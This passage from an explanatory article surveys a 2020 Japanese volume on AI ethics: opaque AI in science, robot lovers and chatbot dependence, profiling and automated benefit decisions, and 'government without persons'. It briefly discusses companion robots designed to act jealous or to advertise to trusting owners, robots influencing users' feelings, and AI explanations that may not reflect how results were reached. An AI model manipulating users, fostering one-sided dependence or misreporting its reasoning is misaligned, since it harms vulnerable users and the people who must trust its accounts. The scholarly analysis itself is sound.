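Uehara shares some of these worries but doubts that AI will cut people off from science soon. He points out that science already contains black boxes, namely other scientists' brains. None of the about 3,000 people who signed a paper on the Higgs boson understood the whole project in detail, and they relied on colleagues whose thinking they could not inspect.

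Some researchers take this as a reason not to worry about AI at all, which Uehara says sounds like mere defiance. He would rather study why people trust one another's brains and where AI belongs in the division of labour. He proposes that AI could help neuroscientists understand the brain, and that their findings could help explain AI. For the time being, he expects new fields of this kind to bring AI, science and people closer together.

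Relying on an opaque AI model is only partly like relying on colleagues. A physicist can ask a colleague to justify a step, so in a large team each part of the work is understood by someone. When an opaque model does part of the work, there may be nobody who understands that part. The model's explanations would help only if they accurately described how it reached its results, and Uehara notes that using a second AI system to check them would raise the same doubt about the second system.

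A mathematical result from 2026 allows a partial test. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to a point of the same space. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month, in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

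Unlike an oracle's answer, the counterexample can therefore be checked without trusting the machine. A mathematician can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. The check doesn't explain why such a map exists or how anyone might have thought of it, which leaves work for people like Tao. This fits Uehara's forecast, but it also resembles a Ted Chiang story, described at the start of Kureha's paper, in which the remaining human researchers interpret the discoveries of superior minds. Mathematics is also an easy case, because this result can be checked without knowing how the model reached it, whereas a network that predicts cancer from scans offers no such check.

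The result is a bigger problem for Kureha's account of creativity. It is new to humanity, surprising and valuable, and his objection to brute force doesn't apply. He could still say that people had set the problem and that the answer lay in a space mathematicians had already defined. But mathematicians would surely have called a person creative for finding it, and by Kureha's own rule, whether work is creative shouldn't depend on who does it.

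According to Kureha's slides from December 2023, the philosopher Keiichi Noe argued that generative AI can take over only "normal science", research within an accepted framework, and cannot replace the framework. The counterexample doesn't refute him, because it answers an existing question in existing terms, as most human research does.

### Robots as objects of love

Who wrote the chapter "AI and sexual love" is unconfirmed. The philosopher Reina Saijo had written on the subject in *性愛の対象としてのロボットをめぐる社会状況と倫理的懸念* (2013), and KAKEN lists a 2018 talk of hers on the ethics of sex robots. KAKEN doesn't list the chapter, but it covers only grant-funded work, so the omission is weak evidence either way about whether she wrote it.

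In her 2013 paper, Saijo defines a robot lover as a robot made to be a person's romantic or sexual partner. It is a kind of social robot, one that communicates and forms personal relationships with people. It need not look human or feel anything. She leaves aside robots with human-like consciousness, so her question comes before Inaba's question of what people would owe a robot that was a person.

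One early example was Roxxxy, a life-size female robot shown in the United States in 2010. Buyers could choose its looks and personality. By 2013 the maker's website had disappeared. Saijo found better evidence of demand in Japanese dating games. *LovePlus*, a 2009 game for a handheld console, ran in real time, so players had to switch it on at the right hour for a date. In 2010 a travel company sold a tour based on a trip in the game, with bedding for two in each room.

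Saijo discusses five ethical concerns. One is that some people would regard sex with a robot as deviant, and Catholic teaching would condemn it. She replies that both supporters and sceptics accept that sexual norms change, so disapproval alone cannot justify a ban.

A second concern is that love for a robot is false because the robot cannot return it. Saijo separates whether robots can love people from whether people can love robots. Blay Whitby, who was sceptical that people can love robots, allowed that the concept of love might change if enough people called their attachment to robots love. Saijo thinks this possibility doesn't settle the matter for either side.

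In *Can we defend the values of human-robot and human-AI intimate relationships?*, Takeshita (2023) argues that people cannot have a valuable intimate relationship with current AI, on the typical account of what makes human intimacy valuable. Anyone who thinks relationships with AI are as valuable as those between humans would have to reject that account, and Takeshita sees a difficulty there too. Changing how people use the word "love" wouldn't solve the problem, because it wouldn't show that the new kind of love was as valuable.

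The third concern is dependence. Matthias Scheutz, who studies human–robot interaction, feared that a robot's owner might do harm to please it. If designers made a robot act jealous to seem realistic, its owner might leave a partner or abandon a pet. The manufacturer could also use the robot to advertise to an owner who trusted it. Saijo replies that people also become dependent on gambling and shopping, and that blatant advertising would annoy them. Still, she thinks the danger deserves more attention with robots, because people become attached to them more easily than to cars or appliances.

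Fourth, designers may impose their own ideas of how lovers should behave. A robot might react in ways that no person would, and a user who came to expect the same of people could hurt them. Saijo holds that designers must therefore think about which behavior they copy, but does not treat the problem as an argument against making the robots.

Saijo's last concern is commercial sex. David Levy, the best-known advocate of robot lovers, argued that robots could help people who cannot find partners and could free sex workers from a stigmatised job. Critics answer that selling sex degrades women, and the same objection could apply to robots if most were female figures made for men, as most sex dolls are. Saijo adds that sex workers could lose their income, and that calling their work undesirable may itself be discriminatory. She concludes that none of the five concerns justifies a complete ban,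 but that designers and users must take them seriously.

Dependence has become the most pressing concern, because it applies even to a chatbot without a body, whether or not it is conscious. In 2017, Kukita told the communications ministry that machines would take over some of the emotional labour between lovers. Jeong Taechang (2025), in *친밀성, 친밀관계와 물화*, uses the term "artificial intimacy" for cases in which technology produces a feeling like intimacy or satisfies the desire for a close relationship. Jeong expects advanced AI and robots to change the whole structure of intimate life, turning closeness into a product.

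Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied the effects of such use in a four-week randomised trial, reported in "How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use" (2025). They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

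Scheutz recommended that designers avoid features that encourage one-sided attachment, but the trial suggests that these features may be hard to identify. Compared with open-ended conversation, personal conversation slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Among heavy users, however, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence.

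## Law, profiling and government by AI

Five chapters of the 2020 volume deal with law and government. A person who needs public money usually cannot choose who decides on the application, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a benefits office for help with her rent. The office's AI system compares her with earlier applicants, predicts that she will find work within three months and refuses her.

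Three of the five chapters have confirmed authors. Narihara wrote the one on architecture and law. Inonohara's bibliography credits "AI and government" to Inaba and Shimpei Okamoto, who had worked with Kukita to translate a book on teaching ethics to robots. Ohya lists "Profiling, reasons, personhood" as his own in *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治* (2021), a paper on "government without persons" for the communications ministry's journal. "AI and its moral capacity" and "The governance of AI" have no confirmed authors.

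### Rules and designs

A law sets a rule, usually with a penalty for breaking it. People can still break the rule, then argue in court that it is unjust or doesn't cover their case. Architecture instead makes the forbidden act impossible. Ohya takes an example from Ken Suzuki, who imagined a cigarette that checks who is nearby and how much its owner has smoked, and won't light if there is a problem. The smoker can't commit an offence, so there is no hearing in which to challenge the rule.

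Design can also limit people's choices without their noticing. Ohya, who has high blood pressure, imagines a vending machine that reads his medical records and leaves salty soup off the screen, so that he may never learn it was for sale. Under the rule of law, by contrast, governments publish their rules in advance so that people can adjust their behaviour.

If a law sets an income limit for rent support, the woman can look up the limit and show that she earns less. If the online form closes when her profile fails, she may never receive a decision she could appeal. Architecture can also make objections easier, since a law could require the form to issue a written refusal and explain how to challenge it.

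Narihara and Ohya were also studying these questions together. In *Justice, Liberty, and Artificial Intelligence*, Usami, Ohya and colleagues describe a 2019–2021 research project that aimed to develop a theory of distributive justice for a society that uses AI widely. Narihara was a member of the project, and architecture is one of its keywords.

### Profiles and reasons

Profiling means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour from data and treating the person accordingly. Ohya describes his chapter as a somewhat critical examination of the constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, who wrote about AI and respect for the individual in 2017. One problem Yamamoto raised was that automated systems may treat people only as bundles of attributes.

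Akemi Yokota (2019), reviewing Yamamoto's edited book *AIと憲法* ("AI and the Constitution"), explains that he wanted constitutional law both to restrain the state and to require it to protect constitutional principles in the market. His aim was to use AI while keeping efficiency within moderate bounds. This duty would matter to the rent applicant if a private company had supplied her profile.

The complaint about attributes needs refining, because ordinary law uses them too. An income limit, for example, leaves out almost everything else about an applicant. But legislators publicly chose income as the criterion, and its connection with need is obvious. A profile may rely on hundreds of attributes that nobody chose for a stated reason, and on correlations that nobody can explain.

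Suppose the office tells the woman that 80% of people with similar records found work within three months. Even if this is true, she can't answer it unless she knows which records the system used. She may have started caring for a sick parent, which would make the comparison misleading. The office owes her at least the facts that counted against her, the rule that makes them relevant, and a chance to correct any facts that are wrong. Clerks also generalise from earlier cases, and may invent a respectable reason for their decision afterwards. But she can tell a clerk about her parent and ask whether it changes the decision.

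In his 2021 paper, Ohya accepts that profiling may lose sight of the individual, who judges independently and sometimes makes choices that are best neither for society nor for herself. He does not assume that this individual deserves protection, and he wants critics of profiling to explain why she should be protected.

### Who answers for the refusal

Local governments have a practical motive for using such systems. At a University of Tokyo roundtable, *座談会「AIと法」* (2023), the constitutional scholar George Shishido said the population was shrinking and fewer people wanted to be public servants, while the work was growing. He feared that officials who did not understand AI would treat its output as a message from a god and tell people they had been refused because the AI said so.

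One option Shishido described is to treat AI legally as a tool, so that a person or an organisation is always responsible. He suggested building on the law of agency, which governs what happens when one person acts through another. The responsible party might be the developer, the company using the system or an employee, so it may still be unclear which of them the applicant should sue.

It would also be hard to make sense of blaming the machine. Inonohara's survey includes the philosopher Kenneth Himma's argument that a responsible agent must be open to reward and punishment, and so must be able to feel better or worse. Taku Sasaki adapts a different theory, on which responsibility depends on a mechanism that responds suitably to reasons and does not require conscious deliberation. Even if a future benefits system met Sasaki's condition, holding it responsible would not help the woman pay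 her rent.

According to Inonohara, Ohya has identified two obstacles to giving AI legal rights. AI may lack vulnerability, so that penalties cannot hurt it. It may also lack individuality. For example, a court trying to hold the benefits system liable might find a thousand copies running in different towns.

Arisa Ema (2023), in *AI ガバナンスの課題と展望*, a working paper on AI governance, points out that different organisations often supply the data, the model and the finished service. Soichiro Kozuka, in *AI 原則の事業者による実施とコーポレートガバナンス*, wants companies to build AI principles into their corporate governance and into the contracts between these organisations. Such contracts can settle who pays for a mistake. It would be simplest for the applicant if the benefits office always answered to her and then recovered its losses from its suppliers.

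Ema also writes that where AI supports a human decision, people must be able to supervise and override it. Japan's health ministry, for example, treats medical AI as an aid and leaves the final judgment to the doctor. An override helps the woman only if the official has the time, information and authority to use it. Shishido also wanted human contact at the end of the process, mainly to confirm that the person on the digital record exists and is who the office thinks they are. Such a check could confirm the woman's identity without anyone reviewing the refusal.

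### Government without persons

In a 2021 paper, Ohya goes further and considers a society that no longer relies on anyone to make such decisions. The paper starts from Society 5.0, the Japanese government's name since 2016 for a future that merges digital and physical space. Some critics called this a buzzword, or merely an answer to Germany's "Industrie 4.0" programme. Ohya thinks it describes a new way of governing.

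He builds up to this by describing two earlier stages. Industrial society made things efficiently. A blacksmith had to master perhaps a hundred steps to make a screw, while a worker on a conveyor belt needed only one. Information society then separated information from things, so news no longer had to travel as ink on paper. But people still had to connect the two. For example, convenience-store clerks used to press a key for each customer's apparent age so that the chain could learn who was buying what. They could guess wrong or not bother, and Ohya says they had been entering him as a man in his forties for about twenty years.

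Similar problems occur when information has to change something in the physical world. A navigation system may find a way round a traffic jam, but the driver may not take it because they are distracted or dislike the look of an unfamiliar road. Ohya therefore sees humans as the unreliable link between data and physical things.

In Society 5.0, sensors collect data, AI processes it and machines carry out the result. Ohya's everyday example is an air conditioner that measures people's skin temperature and movements to judge whether they are comfortable. People can set a thermostat dishonestly, but they can't choose not to have goose bumps. The machine still needs people in the room, but only as objects to observe, and it would work worse if they acted deliberately. Ohya calls this kind of rule "government without persons" (人格なき統治).

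He takes its benefits seriously. The air conditioner can protect babies, sick people and old people who do not notice that they are overheating. Self-driving cars could clear traffic jams by choosing other routes, and all this would save energy. In a pandemic, services could continue with less human contact. A benefits office that detected hardship in its own data could pay people who were too ill or ashamed to apply.

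### Lies, leniency and disobedience

People lose the ability to obstruct the system, which Ohya argues had helped to make older forms of rule legitimate. In his opening example, a poor mother buys one bowl of noodles, gives it to her child and says that she isn't hungry. A smart speaker in the restaurant then announces that she needs food. Sensors that prevent fraud would also expose her generous lie.

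Disobedience can be admirable too. In Greek myth, the king of Troy orders a servant to kill the king's newborn son, Paris, but the servant leaves the baby on a mountain instead. If machines had carried out the order, no servant could have refused it. Ohya fears that automatic enforcement would also end civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to show that it is wrong.

Law has also relied on leniency. Police don't enforce every minor rule strictly, and the law excuses some acts that would otherwise break its rules, such as self-defence. Ohya describes a Chinese system that recognises jaywalkers on camera and shows their names and faces on street screens. He asks what the system would do to a pedestrian who turned back against the red light to help an old person who had fallen.

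Such systems allow milder punishments. Where the police catch few offenders, each penalty has to be severe enough to deter the rest. For a fine to cost offenders 500 yen on average, it has to be 50,000 yen if the police catch one in a hundred, but only 500 yen if cameras catch everyone. Ohya expects legal safeguards to become lighter along with the penalties. That might be tolerable for jaywalking, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to decisions about benefits, where an automatic refusal could make someone lose her home.

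A sympathetic clerk might bend the rules for an applicant, but the same clerk could also be harsher with applicants he dislikes, and nobody may notice either. Ohya acknowledges that human imperfection leaves work undone but also lets people adapt the law to cases lawmakers didn't foresee. A published hardship exception, with an official who has to give reasons for using it, would keep some of the benefit of leniency and make favouritism easier to detect.

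Ohya thinks this explains why official writing on AI insists so much on human-centred values. People bring some humanity to the rules they carry out without anyone planning it, but when machines carry out the rules, designers who are also imperfect people have to put that humanity in beforehand.

### Better decisions and the right to decide

Even if the office's system became better than any clerk at judging who needs help, that alone wouldn't give it legitimacy, which is a government's right to rule, as distinct from its power to rule. A neighbour might also judge need better than the clerk, but the applicant wouldn't have to accept the neighbour's refusal. The office gets its authority from a law that elected representatives passed and can repeal.

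The legal philosopher Tatsuo Inoue opposes paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good, partly because no ruler is free from human weakness. Ohya answers that groups can sometimes decide better than individuals, and that denying this would remove one of the main justifications for democracy. He also thinks it reckless to rely on Inoue's argument as AI improves. Opponents of paternalism need a reason for letting people choose badly even when a machine would choose better. Ohya quotes the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy.

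The dispute depends partly on what happiness is. A system could measure and pursue it without asking anyone if it consists of objective interests, but not if it depends on a person's own choices. The system might correctly calculate that the rent applicant would be better off in a cheaper town, but she has the best claim to decide whether to give up living near her parent.

"AI and its moral capacity" is about the conditions for legitimate government by AI, according to its subtitle. The literature that Inonohara surveys separates the question of which moral principles a machine should follow from the question of what would make it a moral agent. Colin Allen and colleagues asked both in 2000. To be a moral agent, a machine may only need to follow a programmed rule, or it may have to reflect on the rule, or even be able to break it deliberately. On the last view, a benefits system that could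 only obey its rules would not be a moral agent.

Okamoto and Inaba's "AI and government" discusses Joanna Bryson's 2010 paper "Robots should be slaves", and Inonohara refers to those pages when saying that her argument is more complicated than its title. He reads Bryson as wanting to keep robots as non-human servants, because treating them as people would create real slaves, and protecting them could use up resources that people need. On his reading, she does not defend human slavery. If the benefits system is a servant in this sense, the authority it exercises belongs to the office. Inaba had already reserved personhood for machines that could answer for their acts.

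The volume also includes a discussion of science fiction and ethics between Inaba, the novelist Hirotaka Tobi and others. Inonohara cites Inaba's remarks from this discussion when dividing AI ethics into two fields, one about regulating systems that exist or soon will, and the other about imagined machines with a high degree of autonomy. A chapter on legitimate rule by AI could fall in either field, because an office can hand decisions to a machine long before machines are capable of moral judgment.

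### Governing by trial and error

Ohya worries about removing persons from government, whereas Tatsuhiko Inatani, in his article *人・法・ロボット* ("People, Law, Robots", 2023), objects to building government around an idealised person. Like Kukita, he thinks that modern ideas of responsibility depend on an autonomous individual guided by reason and free will. Psychologists have found that human judgment is systematically biased, and people who work with complex machines depend on them heavily. Punishing one of these people for a mistake may not improve the system, and may make it worse.

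Inatani also shares Hori's doubt that rules written in advance can cover how connected AI systems interact. His alternative is "agile governance", which the economy ministry had set out in reports based on expert discussions. He sat on the ministry's study group and helped to shape the programme. Under this approach, whoever develops or uses a technology assesses how it affects people's happiness, sets goals, takes technical measures and monitors the results, then repeats the cycle quickly. Those affected take part where necessary, and the state changes its laws as everyone learns.

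In Inatani's view, people and technology change each other, as people and dogs do. He therefore considers a robot that influences someone's feelings or decisions acceptable if it helps that person live better. He finds the European Union's draft AI law more conservative because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems and treats manipulation with caution.

Both authors start from the premise that people make mistakes, but Ohya values a person who can depart from the rule in the case at hand, while agile governance corrects the rule for later cases. If the benefits office finds after six months that its system underestimates carers' needs, it can fix the fault for later applicants, but by then the woman may have lost her flat. She needs a fast individual appeal even if the office later fixes the system.

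Organisations that assess their own technology also have a conflict of interest. Inatani mentions plans to reward those that do it sincerely and punish the others more severely, which would work only if an outsider could tell which were sincere.

Ema objects that companies cannot realistically keep up with laws that change all the time. She prefers to meet rapid change with non-binding frameworks and tools. She also contrasts software developers' habit of releasing a product and repairing it later with the safety culture of medicine and transport, where even small failures may be unacceptable. Rent support arguably needs the same caution as medicine, since the people on whom an office tries out its system can't easily cope with an error.

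Ohya at first presented agile governance as an example of the fast, light cycle of discipline he feared. He qualified this in a footnote, noting that agile governance mainly aims for governments to improve their own rules quickly, whereas the Chinese system tries to change citizens' behaviour more efficiently.

### Japanese policy and the book's reception

The economy ministry published three reports on "governance innovation" from 2020 to 2022. The first report's subtitle, about redesigning law and architecture, is close to the title of Narihara's chapter, but the similar wording doesn't show that officials had read it. The second report, published in July 2021, developed agile governance, and the third reviewed its progress. Also in July 2021, the ministry issued guidelines to help companies put AI principles into practice, as ministry official Takuya Izumi explained at a Hitachi forum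 that October.

By then, Kozuka wrote, countries had largely agreed on the content of the principles, and the next task was for companies to apply them. Sony had published its own in 2018, and Fujitsu, NEC and NTT Data followed in 2019. Ema found that the growing number of tools and checklists left companies unsure which to use. Demanding full internal controls would favour large firms over start-ups, and some companies might avoid inspection by saying that their product contained no AI.

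The state was also removing legal obstacles to automation. According to Inatani, by 2023 it planned to amend nearly 10,000 provisions that required, for example, visual inspection, in-person training or paper notices. In April 2023, the G7's digital ministers recognised a need for shared approaches to agile governance.

The 2020 volume was one of several Japanese books on these subjects. Yokota noted a run of legal works on AI between 2016 and 2018. Six months after the volume appeared, *AI to Shakai to Ho* (Shishido, Ohya and colleagues, 2020) collected two years of discussions on AI, society and law from a legal magazine.

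Other scholars used the 2020 volume. Inonohara cites both "AI and government" and the science fiction discussion, so the book entered the academic debate on robots' moral status. In the communications ministry's journal, Ohya refers to his own chapter, but that shows only that he still stood by it.

Among the book's editors, the best evidence of influence on policy is for Fukuda. His Osaka University research profile (2022) covers risks such as profiling that reveals private facts and AI that makes government decisions opaque. According to the profile, some of his findings informed discussions at the communications ministry and Japan's contribution to the OECD's work. He was also asking whether Japan needed binding rules for riskier uses of AI, because voluntary guidelines are hard to make effective. The profile lists five of his publications on AI but not the 2020 book, so this influence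 cannot be credited to the book.
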